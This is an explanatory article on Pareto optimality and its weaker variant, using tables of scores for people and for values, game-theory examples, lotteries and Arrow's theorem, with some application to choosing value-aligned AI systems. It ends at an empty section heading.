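# Pareto optimality and the weaker test that no alternative is better on every value

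## Participants, values and scores

Pareto optimality is a test for choices that affect several people. An outcome passes when no available alternative would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. The test is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer who became an economist. Economists still use it to judge markets and taxes.

AI researchers have borrowed Pareto optimality for a different purpose, choosing one system that has to serve several values, such as equality and fairness. Some use a weaker version that rejects a system only if an alternative scores better on every value. Both versions start from a table of scores, and most of what can go wrong later depends on where those scores came from.

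### One table, for people and for values

Suppose Ana and Ben share a workshop and need to choose among four sets of rules for using it. Each person has scored every set from 0 to 10 for how well it suits them.

| Rules | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 4 |

Ana and Ben both prefer B to D. Ben also prefers B to C, while Ana has no preference between those two. They disagree about whether A or B is better, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them.

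The columns can also stand for values instead of people. Suppose the first column is "safety", meaning how well each set of rules protects people from injury, and the second is "access", meaning how many people get to use the tools. The numbers are the same, so the comparisons don't change. B still beats D in both columns, B still ties with C in one column and beats it in the other, and A and B each still score higher than the other in one column.

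Scores have a different standing when they belong to values, because a participant can object or consent to a proposal and a value cannot. If the workshop currently runs on D, Ana and Ben will both vote to switch to B, and much of the switch's moral force comes from the fact that nobody affected has a complaint. When the columns are values, B's advantage over D is only a fact about two measurements, which somebody chose and may have chosen badly. It is hard to contradict Ana about what suits Ana, but a designer who measures safety by counting injuries will overlook near misses. A person left out of the table can also complain, whereas someone else has to notice that a value is missing.

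### Games, outcomes and the feasible set

The vocabulary for the version with people comes from game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as a situation in which at least one agent can do as well as possible only by anticipating how others will respond. The agents are called players. A player's strategy is a complete plan for responding to every strategy the others might use. The outcome is what happens as a result of all the players' chosen strategies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes winning and feeling guilty among the possible consequences. A player's payoff is a number that records how highly the player ranks the outcome.

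In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. If the fugitive takes the safe bridge and the pursuer is there, the fugitive's payoff is 0 and the pursuer's is 1, written (0, 1). If the pursuer is at another bridge, the payoffs are (1, 0). Such a list is called a score vector, and it shows how well one option does for each participant or, in the other reading, on each value. The workshop's option A has the score vector (9, 2).

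As in a game, a designer picking a system faces a set of possible results, each with a vector of scores. The choice is not quite a game, because values have scores but no strategies, and they do not react to what the designer does.

That collection is the feasible set, which contains every outcome or system that somebody could actually choose. In a game, these are the outcomes the players' strategies can jointly produce, and in a design problem they are the candidates available to the designer. What counts as available is partly a judgement. Game theorists base it on the purpose of the analysis and may change it when they refine the model. The judgement matters because an option passes or fails only by comparison with the rest of the set. For example, if the landlord forbids B, neither Ana nor Ben can improve on C without making the other worse off.

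### Comparing without a common unit

xᵢ is the score of option x in column i. Option x is at least as good as y for participant i when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ, and strictly better when xᵢ > yᵢ. The two differ only when the scores are tied. B and C have the same score for Ana, so B is at least as good as C for her but not strictly better. B is both for Ben because it has a higher score than C in his column.

Each of these comparisons is between numbers in the same column, so only the order of the numbers in that column matters. Economists call such a scale ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who ranks three bundles of goods from best to worst. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 represent it equally well.

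If Ana's scores in the workshop example change from 9, 5, 5 and 3 to 100, 1, 1 and 0, and Ben's stay the same, Ana's ranking doesn't change, including the tie. Neither does the truth of any statement of the form "B is at least as good as C for Ana". So Ana and Ben don't need to agree on what a point is worth.

Two other ways of choosing, by total and by lowest score, give different results after the change. With the original numbers, B has a higher total than A (13 against 11) and a higher lowest score (5 against 2). With the new ones, A has the higher total (102 against 9) and the higher lowest score (2 against 1). Adding Ana's score to Ben's, or asking which of the two is lower, makes sense only if a point means the same thing in both columns.

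The same holds when the columns are values. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026), a paper on the technical governance of AI, notes that judging conduct by the values it promotes doesn't require a numerical scale. The judgements may give only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs, such as A and B, unranked.

### Where the idea came from

The economist Francis Edgeworth had most of the idea of Pareto optimality before Pareto did. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) imagined two parties bargaining over terms that neither could change alone, such as Robinson Crusoe's wages to Friday and Friday's labour in return. He defined a settlement as a contract that "cannot be varied with the consent of all the parties to it". There are indefinitely many settlements, and they form a line that he called the contract curve. Any move along the curve makes one party better off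 and the other worse off, so bargaining alone does not determine where on it the two will stop.

Ana would neither gain nor lose by a move from C to B, so it is unclear whether she would consent to it. Edgeworth considered both possibilities. He first let the parties keep moving as long as one gained and the other did not lose, then supposed that the second party would hold out for a real gain, and he arrived at the same curve both times. Wages and hours can change by tiny amounts, so the party who gains can usually give the other a small share of the gain. Ana and Ben have four fixed options and cannot make such adjustments, so whether C is a settlement depends on whether Ana would agree to the move.

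According to Mornati's *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (2013), Pareto set out to prove that free competition serves society best. His first proof, in 1894, added up the satisfactions of different individuals, and the economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that these cannot be added. Pareto reworked the argument several times. By 1906, in his *Manual of Political Economy*, he defined society's maximum as a position from which any small move makes some people better off and others worse off. *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (2012) traces the modern term to a passage in that book. The result was not what Pareto had hoped for, and Mornati shows him conceding that pure economics could not determine whether private property or collectivism was the better way to reach the maximum.

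Pareto and Edgeworth both considered small moves away from wherever the parties stood. The modern definition compares an option with every other option in the feasible set, near or far. Engineers and mathematicians adopted that version for design problems, replacing people with objectives such as cost, weight or fuel use. A designer discards any design if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, then weighs up the designs that remain. This use came well before anyone thought of applying the definition to the values of an AI system.

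The word "optimal" has long had critics. *The Paretian System*, on the History of Economic Thought Website, recounts the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's complaint that Pareto had confused his maximum with the best state of society, when infinitely many allocations meet Pareto's condition. The economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2015), made the same complaint in *The most misleading definition in economics*. He argued that "optimal" suggests a single best outcome, yet an allocation can qualify when one person owns all the wealth and everyone else barely subsists. The statistician Cosma Shalizi replied in the comments that the word doesn't suggest uniqueness to him. Many economists now call the same property "Pareto efficiency", though John Q thinks "efficient" is hardly an improvement, since it doesn't match the ordinary meaning of that word either. Berthonnet and Delclite (2015),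 in *Pareto-Optimality or Pareto-Efficiency*, studied a database of 10,000 publications and found "efficiency" gradually displacing "optimality" since the 1970s. They interpret the change as a retreat from saying what ought to happen towards describing what does.

### What counts as a score for a value

Value alignment means getting a system's goals and behaviour to fit human values. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) made this computable in *Value alignment*. They represent values through preferences and define the alignment of a norm, which is a rule for the agents in a system, with a value. Their model can combine preferences across a group of agents, a set of values, or both, so one table can include both people and values.

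Filling in the table is the harder part. Montes and Sierra (2022) get their scores from simulation in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*. They impose rules on an artificial society, let it run for a fixed number of steps, and grade its final state against a value. The grade ranges from −1, for a state that strongly opposes the value, to 1, for one that strongly promotes it. Chance affects each run, so they average the grades over many runs.

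Before grading can start, the designer has to decide what the value means in that setting. Equality might mean redistributing wealth in a tax system and splitting chores evenly in a household. For their simulated taxpayers, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. The equality score of a state is 1 − 2 × Gini, so a Gini index of 0.3 gives a score of 0.4. They put every value on the same range, from −1 to 1, to make values easier to compare, but this does not make 0.4 on equality worth as much as 0.4 on another value.

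Training language models, the programs behind chatbots, produces a different kind of number. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns from many such choices to give the preferred response the higher number. The language model being trained then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

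The reward model's scores have no natural zero. In the usual method, if two responses get rewards r and s, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r − s)). Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predictions. A large lead means that people consistently pick the higher-scoring response, but not necessarily that it is much better, since they may be choosing based on a difference that none of them cares much about.

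Sometimes a person ranks responses without giving them scores or saying how far apart they are. A written principle, such as "prefer the response that is less likely to help someone commit a crime", can also produce a ranking once a person or another model applies it to each pair. Applying a principle produces a judgment on every pair, much as asking Ana would, but a principle, like safety, cannot refuse a bargain. Rankings are enough to establish that one response is strictly better than another according to a person or principle. They give no meaning to a total or a lowest score, and they cannot record ties if raters must always pick a winner.

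## Pareto optimality and the only way it can fail

In the workshop, B suits both Ana and Ben better than D does. B also suits Ben better than C does, and makes no difference to Ana. One relation covers both cases. Option y dominates option x when two conditions hold:

- yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every participant i
- yᵢ > xᵢ for at least one participant i

An option is Pareto optimal when no option in the feasible set dominates it. The score vectors were A (9, 2), B (5, 8), C (5, 5) and D (3, 4), so only A and B are Pareto optimal.

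Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, explain the idea with payments in two currencies whose exchange rate is unknown. The recipient usually can't tell which of two bundles is worth more, but 10 units of the first currency and 3 of the second are certainly worth more than 9 and 3, even though the amounts of the second currency are equal.

### Negating the definition

An alternative x is Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative dominates it. So x fails to be Pareto optimal exactly when some feasible y dominates it, which means that y leaves every participant at least as well off as x does and at least one of them better off. There is no other way to fail, because this condition is the negation of the definition.

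If x is Pareto optimal, each alternative either makes somebody worse off or makes nobody better off. An alternative that makes nobody worse off and nobody better off must give everyone the same score as x, so two options with identical scores can both be Pareto optimal.

"At least one" person must gain, but more than one can. Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, divides 100 apples and 100 bananas between two people. In one version, the first person likes apples and doesn't care about bananas, and the second likes bananas and doesn't care about apples. If the first person has a banana, giving it to the second makes the second better off without making the first worse off. The only Pareto-optimal division therefore gives the first person all the apples and the second all the bananas. In another version, both people like both fruits, but one values an apple as much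 as two bananas and the other values a banana as much as two apples. As long as the first has a banana and the second has an apple, they can swap one for one and both gain. A division is not Pareto optimal if either kind of improvement is possible, but it fails the weaker test only if everybody can gain.

A single alternative has to meet both conditions. If the options are (5, 5), (6, 4) and (4, 6), Ana does better under (6, 4) than under (5, 5), and Ben does better under (4, 6). But each of those alternatives is worse than (5, 5) for the other person, so (5, 5) is Pareto optimal.

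An option can be unequal and still pass. A gives Ana 9 and Ben 2, and it passes because Ana would get at least four points fewer under every other set of rules. An option can also pass when another has a larger total. B's total is 13 and A's is 11, but moving from A to B would leave Ana worse off.

What most people prefer doesn't matter either. Suppose Cleo joins the workshop and the choice is between (5, 5, 5) and (9, 9, 4), with Cleo's score last. Ana and Ben would each gain four points from (9, 9, 4), but Cleo would lose one, so (5, 5, 5) is Pareto optimal. The other option is Pareto optimal too, since Ana and Ben would lose by moving back.

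### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between a toxic pesticide and integrated pest control, which does without it. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives them these payoffs, with Anil's first:

| | Bala: integrated control | Bala: pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| Anil: integrated control | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Anil: pesticide | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Anil does better with the pesticide whatever Bala does. He gets 4 instead of 3 if Bala avoids it, and 2 instead of 1 if Bala uses it. Bala faces the same payoffs, so if each farmer follows his own interest, both use the pesticide and both get 2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

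The outcome (2, 2) is not Pareto optimal, because (3, 3) is better for both farmers. The other three outcomes are Pareto optimal. Nothing dominates (3, 3), because only (4, 1) and (1, 4) give either farmer more than 3, and each gives the other farmer two points less. Anil gets his highest score only in (4, 1) and Bala only in (1, 4), so nothing dominates those outcomes either.

The exact numbers don't matter here, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs. From highest to lowest, these are the payoffs for defecting alone (here, being the only one to use the pesticide), mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950. They seem to have valued it as a counterexample to the idea that a game's Nash equilibria are its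 natural solutions. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess.

Game theorists also use "dominates" for strategies. For each farmer, the pesticide dominates integrated control because it gives that farmer a better result whichever method the other chooses. But when both follow this dominant strategy, they reach the only outcome that another outcome dominates.

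### Games in which every outcome passes

In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. In Matching Pennies, a standard example, each player shows a penny heads or tails up. One player takes both pennies if they match, and the other takes both if they don't. The payoffs are always (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

Every outcome of such a game is Pareto optimal. If one outcome dominated another, somebody's payoff would be higher and nobody's would be lower, so the total would be higher. But the total is always zero. The same argument works for any fixed total. When the armed pursuer waits for the fugitive at one of three bridges, the payoffs always add up to 1, so the fugitive's escape and capture are both Pareto optimal.

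Shoham and Leyton-Brown contrast this with common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same amount. For example, two drivers meeting on a road without traffic rules each get 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The two matching outcomes are Pareto optimal and the mismatches are not, so the Pareto optimal outcomes are exactly those that are best for both drivers. In a zero-sum game, every outcome is Pareto optimal.

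### Why a finite menu always has a Pareto-optimal option

A finite menu always has at least one option that nothing dominates. For example, a search that starts at D moves to C, which dominates D because 5 is more than 3 and 5 is more than 4. It then moves to B, which dominates C, and ends there because nothing dominates B.

The same procedure works on any finite menu. We start with any option and, as long as something dominates the current option, move to it. If z dominates y and y dominates x, then z is at least as good as x for everyone and better for someone, so z dominates x. Each new option therefore dominates all the earlier ones. The chain can never return to an earlier option, because that option would have to dominate itself, and no score is higher than itself. Since the menu is finite, the chain must stop, and it can stop only at a Pareto-optimal option.

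This also proves the stronger result that whenever the starting option is not Pareto optimal, the option at the end of the chain dominates it. A designer can therefore discard every dominated option, because each has a Pareto-optimal replacement that is no worse in any column. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, use the same absence of cycles to show that undominated options exist.

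An infinite menu may have no Pareto optimal option. Suppose Ana can have any amount of cake short of the whole, and Ben's score never changes. Whatever amount she has, a slightly larger one dominates it. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) rules out such cases by requiring the set of score vectors to be compact, which means that the scores stay within fixed limits and the set includes its own boundary. Its proof starts from any option x, keeps only the options that are at least as good as x for everyone, and picks one with the highest total score. Any option that dominated this pick would also be at least as good as x for everyone and would have a higher total, which is impossible. The total serves only to find one undominated option, so the proof doesn't assume that Ana's points are worth the same as Ben's.

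### Options that dominance does not rank

Ana does better under A and Ben does better under B, so neither option dominates the other and the two are incomparable. Dominance therefore gives only a partial ordering, and there may be several Pareto-optimal options that it does not rank against each other.

Incomparable options are not equally good. A is incomparable with both B and D, and D gives Ben 4 where A gives him 2. If incomparability meant equality, B and D would both be equal to A and therefore to each other, but B is better than D for both people.

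A is Pareto optimal and D is not, but A doesn't dominate D, and moving from D to A would leave Ben two points worse off. D fails because B and C dominate it. CORE Econ points out the same feature in the farmers' game, where (4, 1) is Pareto optimal and (2, 2) is not, but Bala is better off at (2, 2). So an option's failure is a reason to move to an option that dominates it, not to just any Pareto-optimal option. The outcome (2, 2) fails because both farmers would be better off at (3, 3), which is no reason to move to (4, 1) and make Bala worse off.

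### How the menu changes the verdict

The book *no prices no games* includes this dependence in its definition by calling a profile Pareto optimal "in that subset" of the possible profiles. If the landlord forbids B, C becomes Pareto optimal, as the workshop example showed. If the landlord forbids C as well, D becomes Pareto optimal, because the only other option left is A, which is worse for Ben. D still scores (3, 4), so neither person has more reason to like it than before.

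Removing options from a menu can make a failing option pass, but it can't make a passing one fail, because it can't create an option that dominates it. Adding options can only have the opposite effect. If Ana and Ben found a fifth set of rules that scored (9, 9), all four of the old ones would fail.

Sometimes the new options come from choosing at random. In the farmers' game, if the payoff for using the pesticide alone rises from 4 to 7 and the others stay at 3, 2 and 1, the order of the payoffs is the same. The game is therefore still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and (3, 3) is still Pareto optimal among the four outcomes. But if each farmer uses the pesticide at random one time in three, both average about 3.33, which is more than 3.

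The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general condition for games where both players face the same payoffs. If players can choose at random, mutual cooperation remains Pareto optimal only if it pays at least the average of the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone. That average is 2.5 with the original numbers and 4 with the new ones. If the farmers could also coordinate, they could toss one coin to decide who uses the pesticide, and each would average 4.

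### Before and after chance resolves

If we use averages, we have to decide when to judge an option that involves chance. Suppose Alice and George have to divide a car and a house. The car is worth 2 to each of them, while the house is worth 3 to Alice and 9 to George. Each values having both at the sum of the two.

Alice and George toss a coin. On heads Alice gets the car and George the house, for scores of (2, 9), and on tails they get the reverse, for (3, 2). Both results are Pareto optimal. The only other divisions give everything to Alice, (5, 0), or to George, (0, 11), and switching from any of these four divisions to another makes Alice or George worse off.

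Before the toss, Alice can expect (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 and George (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5. Another lottery gives Alice the car for certain and the house with probability 1/3, and George gets the house otherwise. Alice then expects 2 + 3 × 1/3 = 3 and George expects 9 × 2/3 = 6. Both expect more than from the coin toss, although this lottery, like the coin toss, leads only to Pareto-optimal divisions.

Economists call these two judgements ex post (after the event) and ex ante (before it). *On Interim Envy-Free Allocation Lotteries* (2021) calls a lottery ex-post Pareto efficient if every allocation it might produce is Pareto efficient. It calls a lottery ex-ante Pareto efficient if no other lottery gives everyone at least the same expected value and someone a higher one. The coin toss is ex-post Pareto efficient but not ex-ante Pareto efficient.

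Any lottery that passes ex ante also passes ex post. If a lottery gave some probability to a dominated outcome, moving that probability to the dominating outcome would improve it. This argument works only if probability can be moved freely between outcomes, and a designer choosing between a few fixed systems may not be able to do that. For example, Montes and Sierra's alignment scores are averages over simulated runs, so comparing them is an ex-ante judgement. A set of norms can be Pareto optimal on those averages even if some of its runs end in states that are worse on every value than the states another system would have produced.

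Rankings alone also don't determine expected values. If Alice valued the house at 9 instead of 3, she would still rank nothing, the car, the house and both in that order. But every division would then have a total of 11, so no lottery could dominate the coin toss, and the toss would pass ex ante as well.

Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, show that the two standards can differ even with rankings alone. In their example, three people rank six outcomes, a, b, c, x, y and z, and no outcome is worse than another for everyone. An equal lottery over x, y and z gives each person an equal chance of their second, fourth or sixth choice. An equal lottery over a, b and c gives each person an equal chance of their first, third or fifth. Everyone should prefer the second lottery, however much they care about each step in their ranking.

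Their other example bears on the habit of settling disputes with a coin. Five people each approve or disapprove of four outcomes:

| Outcome | People who approve |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 3, 4 |
| b | 2, 5 |
| c | 1, 5 |
| d | 2, 3 |

All four outcomes are Pareto optimal. Suppose one side wants c, the other wants d, and they toss a coin to be fair to both. Persons 1, 2, 3 and 5 then each have an even chance of an outcome they approve of, but person 4 has no chance. A toss between a and b would give all five an even chance.

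### The objection from distribution

As John Q complained, an allocation can be Pareto optimal even when one person owns all the wealth, since nobody else could get anything without making that person worse off. According to CORE Econ, a division of food that leaves some people starving is also Pareto optimal as long as somebody eats all the food and enjoys it even a little.

The economist Amartya Sen traced the trouble with Pareto optimality to a refusal to compare one person's good with another's. The London Review of Books, reviewing his book *On Ethics and Economics*, called the result an "unreasoning obsession with efficiency".

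Defenders reply that the test was meant to rule options out, not to pick one. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* recounts how the Pareto criterion survived when economists, following Lionel Robbins, gave up comparing people's happiness. Unanimity needs no such comparison. Anyone who condemns A's split of 9 and 2 has to claim that Ben's loss matters more than Ana's gain, which is the kind of claim the test was built to avoid. Choosing among the options that pass requires a further principle, such as a bargaining rule.

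The reply is correct as far as the definition goes. It does not justify defending an unequal arrangement merely because it is Pareto optimal, since the test only rules options out. The reply also assumes that the dominating option is achievable. If Anil and Bala cannot reach (3, 3), then (2, 2) is no longer a mistake, and it may well be fairer than (4, 1).

A stricter egalitarian might object even to discarding C. Moving from C to B gives Ben three more points and Ana none, so their scores are no longer equal. If Ana minds the inequality, her score for B should already reflect that, since being better off here means getting what one prefers, which need not be more money or workshop time. If equality matters whether or not Ana minds, it needs its own column, where C would score higher than B. B would then no longer dominate C.

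## Weak Pareto optimality: when no alternative is better for everyone

C fails to be Pareto optimal only because of B, which Ana likes no better than C, but C meets a weaker standard. Option y beats x on every value, or for every participant, when yᵢ > xᵢ for every i. An option is weakly Pareto optimal when no option in the feasible set beats it on every value. The term "strongly Pareto optimal" means Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense and is used when the contrast matters.

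In the workshop, A, B and C are all weakly Pareto optimal. B isn't better than C for everyone because Ana scores 5 under both, and A isn't better than C for everyone because Ben's score would drop from 5 to 2. D isn't weakly Pareto optimal, since B and C each give both people more than D does.

Both tests are standard in the mathematics of optimizing several objectives at once. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define both in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* and call an improvement on every objective "strict dominance". Helfrich, Herzel and colleagues (2023), in *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, call Pareto optimal solutions "efficient" and weakly Pareto optimal solutions "weakly efficient".

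### Why every Pareto-optimal option passes

Every strongly Pareto-optimal option is also weakly Pareto optimal. If y is better than x on every value, then y dominates x, because y is at least as good on every value and strictly better on at least one. So if no option dominates x, no option is better than x on every value.

The converse is false, as C showed. For a starker example, suppose Alice and George are now dividing a violin and a bicycle. Alice values the violin at 10 and the bicycle at 0, while George values each at 5.

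| Division | Alice | George |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gets both | 10 | 0 |
| Alice gets the violin, George the bicycle | 10 | 5 |
| George gets the violin, Alice the bicycle | 0 | 5 |
| George gets both | 0 | 10 |

Giving Alice both is weakly Pareto optimal, because no division gives her more than 10. Yet giving George the bicycle would leave her no worse off.

In the third division, Alice gets the bicycle, which she doesn't want, and George gets the violin, which he likes no more than the bicycle. Swapping the two would give Alice 10 more points and leave George at 5. Giving George both would raise his score to 10 and leave Alice's at 0. Neither change helps both people, so this division passes the weak test too. All four divisions are weakly Pareto optimal, but only the second and fourth are strongly Pareto optimal.

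### How one tied value protects a bad option

Suppose the workshop's owner scores three other sets of rules for safety, access and quiet.

| Rules | Safety | Access | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| G | 6 | 9 | 9 |

F dominates E, since it is equally safe and far better on access and quiet. E is still weakly Pareto optimal, because F only ties with it on safety and G scores lower there. It would be even if its other two scores were zero, since no option scores above E's 7 on safety. Any option that has or shares the highest score on at least one value is weakly Pareto optimal, whatever its other scores.

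E passes the weak test only because it ties with F on safety. If E's safety score were 6.9, F would beat it on all three values and E would fail. So a tenth of a point on safety determines whether F's large leads on access and quiet affect the result.

### Strong improvements and weak optimality

The names are confusing because an option is weakly Pareto optimal when no strong Pareto improvement is available. Some economists call a change a strong Pareto improvement when everyone gains from it. Such changes are harder to find than ordinary Pareto improvements, so it is easier for an option to have none. A strongly Pareto optimal option must have no Pareto improvement of any kind.

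The word "strict" is also ambiguous. Lin and colleagues use it to mean that every objective improves, but some philosophers use "strict Pareto" for a principle that needs only one person to gain. Plain "Pareto optimal" sometimes means the weak property, including in some papers on training language models. The only reliable way to tell which property is meant is to check whether the definition has a strict inequality for everyone or for at least one person.

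### When the two tests agree

The tests disagree about an option only if another option dominates it but none beats it on every value. This can happen only if the dominating option ties with it on some value. If no two options on a menu have the same score on any value, any option that dominates another also beats it on every value, so the tests give the same answers. In the farmers' game, for example, each farmer's payoff is different in all four outcomes, and (2, 2) is the only outcome that fails either test.

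The tests also agree when someone who gains can pass a little of the gain to everyone else. Suppose y dominates x and George is better off under y. If he splits a small enough part of his gain among the others, he is still better off than under x. The others were already at least as well off under y as under x, and now they have slightly more. Everyone is then better off than under x, so x fails the weak test as well as the strong one.

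Money would do this for Alice and George. If George takes the bicycle and pays Alice £1, and a pound is worth a point to each of them, the scores are (11, 4), which is better for both than (10, 0).

ISEG's *Lecture 7*, from a microeconomics course in Lisbon, gives the textbook result that the tests coincide for dividing goods when preferences are continuous and monotonic. Here monotonic means that everyone likes having more of each good, so the others welcome the sliver George gives up. Continuity means that giving up a small enough amount makes only a small difference, so George still comes out ahead. Osborne's two people who each like only one fruit violate monotonicity. Once the apple lover has all the apples, the banana lover has nothing to offer in return for a banana.

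Both conditions are natural when people divide flour, fuel or money, so economists can ignore the difference between the tests in those cases. The difference matters again in the proof that competitive markets are efficient. Suppose everyone has bought the best bundle they can afford, and consider another allocation that everyone strictly prefers. Each person's new bundle must cost more than their budget, or they would have bought it already. Together, the new bundles cost more than all the goods in the economy are worth, so the allocation isn't feasible.

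This shows that the market outcome is weakly Pareto optimal, but not yet that it is strongly Pareto optimal. A person who is indifferent to the proposal might have a new bundle that costs less than their budget, leaving money to cover somebody else's gain. To rule this out, economists assume that for any bundle, each person would prefer some slightly different one. Someone whose new bundle costs less than their budget could then have afforded something better than what they have.

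Tables of values often meet neither condition. F leads on access because more people use the tools, and a few of those users can't be directly traded for more safety. A designer who can make small changes to the rules may find a substitute, such as cutting F's opening hours slightly to pay for a supervisor. That version might beat E on all three values. If the options are fixed, though, the designer has to take F as it is.

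Coarse ratings make ties common. If every rating from 1 to 5 is equally likely, two unrelated ratings match one time in five. The smallest possible gain is also a whole point, so it can't be split and shared. Ceilings on scores cause ties too. If injuries are the measure of safety, two systems that cause none during a trial tie for the top safety score. No alternative can score higher on safety, so both systems pass the weak test, however badly they do on other values.

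### Which test to use

The case for the strong test is that it rules out waste. If Alice keeps both the violin and the bicycle, George goes without something she has no use for, and giving it to him would make nobody worse off. On a finite menu, every dominated option is dominated by some Pareto-optimal option, so a designer can always switch to one that passes the strong test without lowering the score on any value. Anyone who would still keep the dominated option presumably thinks the table leaves something out.

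One argument for the weak test is based on consent. Everyone has a reason to agree to a change that helps everyone, but Alice has no particular reason to sign away the bicycle. Edgeworth's second party, who held out for a real gain, was in the same position. The argument matters if a change needs Alice's signature, but it doesn't apply when the columns are values rather than people.

An egalitarian might also like the weak test because it doesn't discard (5, 5) in favour of (5, 8). But (5, 5) passes only because the two options tie on the first value. The test does discard it in favour of (5.1, 9), which is better on both values, even though the gap between Ana and Ben is wider there than in (5, 8).

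A more practical argument for the weak test is that it is less sensitive to tiny or accidental gains. If (5, 5.01) is available, the strong test rejects (5, 5) over a difference of 0.01 that may be just measurement error, while the weak test does not.

This is true of that pair, but the weak test has the same problem with other pairs. Changing (5, 8) to (5.01, 8) makes it better than (5, 5) for both people, so a difference of a hundredth of a point again changes the result.

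The weak test also doesn't help much when scores are averages over many simulated runs, like Montes and Sierra's, because exact ties are then rare. Suppose E and F are equally safe, but each measured safety score includes a small random error. About half the time, F's measured safety will be higher than E's, so F will beat E on every value and E will fail both tests. The rest of the time, F's will be lower, and F won't count against E under either test. Choosing the weak test makes no difference in either case, because the two tests would disagree about E and F only if their safety scores were tied.

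### Ignoring gains below a set size

A designer who is worried about tiny gains can set a margin of, say, half a point, and reject x only if some option is at least as good on every value and at least half a point better on one. Then (5, 5.01) doesn't count against (5, 5), but (10, 5) still counts against (10, 0), and F still counts against E. Economists have a version of this rule that sets the margin as a percentage. The complaint about tiny gains is a better argument for a margin than for the weak test, because a margin excludes tiny gains without also allowing wasteful options like (10, 0).

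Using a margin requires more information than either of the original tests. Half a point may be a serious difference in safety but a trivial one in quiet, so each value needs its own margin, and setting one requires knowing what a point means for that value.

Small losses are also still a problem. If measurement error puts F's safety at 6.99, F is no longer at least as good as E on every value, and E passes again. The obvious repair is to ignore losses below the margin as well. With three or more values, this can go badly wrong. Take scores out of 100 and a margin of ten points:

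| Option | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 56 | 62 |
| Q | 62 | 50 | 56 |
| R | 56 | 62 | 50 |

Q is 12 points better than P on the first value and only 6 points worse on each of the others, so the rule eliminates P. Likewise, it eliminates Q because of R and R because of P. This leaves no options, although all three are strongly Pareto optimal.

Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, finds a similar fault in a common way of stating the strong requirement. Many well-known authors require the better option to be "not worse" for everyone else, when they should require it to be "at least as good". The two conditions differ when, for some person, neither option is better and the two aren't exactly equal. Hedden argues that the "not worse" version is false because it implies cycles in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

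Tolerating small losses is safer when the aim is only to shorten a list. Helfrich and colleagues describe approximation sets, where for every feasible option, some member of the set is at least as good on every objective, within a chosen factor. With a factor of 1.15, any two of P, Q and R form such a set, but no single one does. P can stand in for R, for example, because R leads it only by 56 to 50 and 62 to 56, both within the factor. Leaving R off the list means only that P is close enough. It doesn't rank P above R, so it can't create a cyclic ranking.

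### The weak Pareto principle

Weak Pareto optimality is a property of an option on a particular menu, whereas the weak Pareto principle requires a collective ranking to put A above B whenever every participant strictly prefers A to B. Majority voting between two options satisfies this principle, since a unanimous group is also a majority.

The economist Kenneth Arrow made the principle one of the conditions of his impossibility theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, the theorem concerns procedures that turn people's rankings into a collective one. With three or more alternatives, no procedure can obey the weak Pareto principle and also do all of the following:

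- handle every combination of individual rankings
- always produce a ranking without cycles
- avoid making one person a dictator
- rank each pair using only people's preferences between those two

Arrow thought that nobody could dispute the Pareto condition except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

If a ranking obeys the principle, its top option is weakly Pareto optimal, because any option that was better for everyone would have to be ranked higher. But a ranking can have a weakly Pareto optimal top option and still break the principle lower down. Someone who ranks the original workshop rules B, A, D, C will choose B, which is Pareto optimal. But Ana and Ben both prefer C to D, so C should be ranked above D. This mistake affects the choice only if the landlord forbids A and B, because the person would then choose D over C.

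The strong Pareto principle ranks A above B whenever everyone finds A at least as good and somebody strictly prefers it. It implies the weak principle, and Suzumura (2001), in *Pareto principles from Inch to Ell*, showed that the two are equivalent if several mild conditions hold and people can be compensated in some infinitely divisible good. Such compensation resembles George's payment to Alice. Suzumura concedes that it is the one assumption that may seem strong, and says that the result depends on it.

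### Two people and one book

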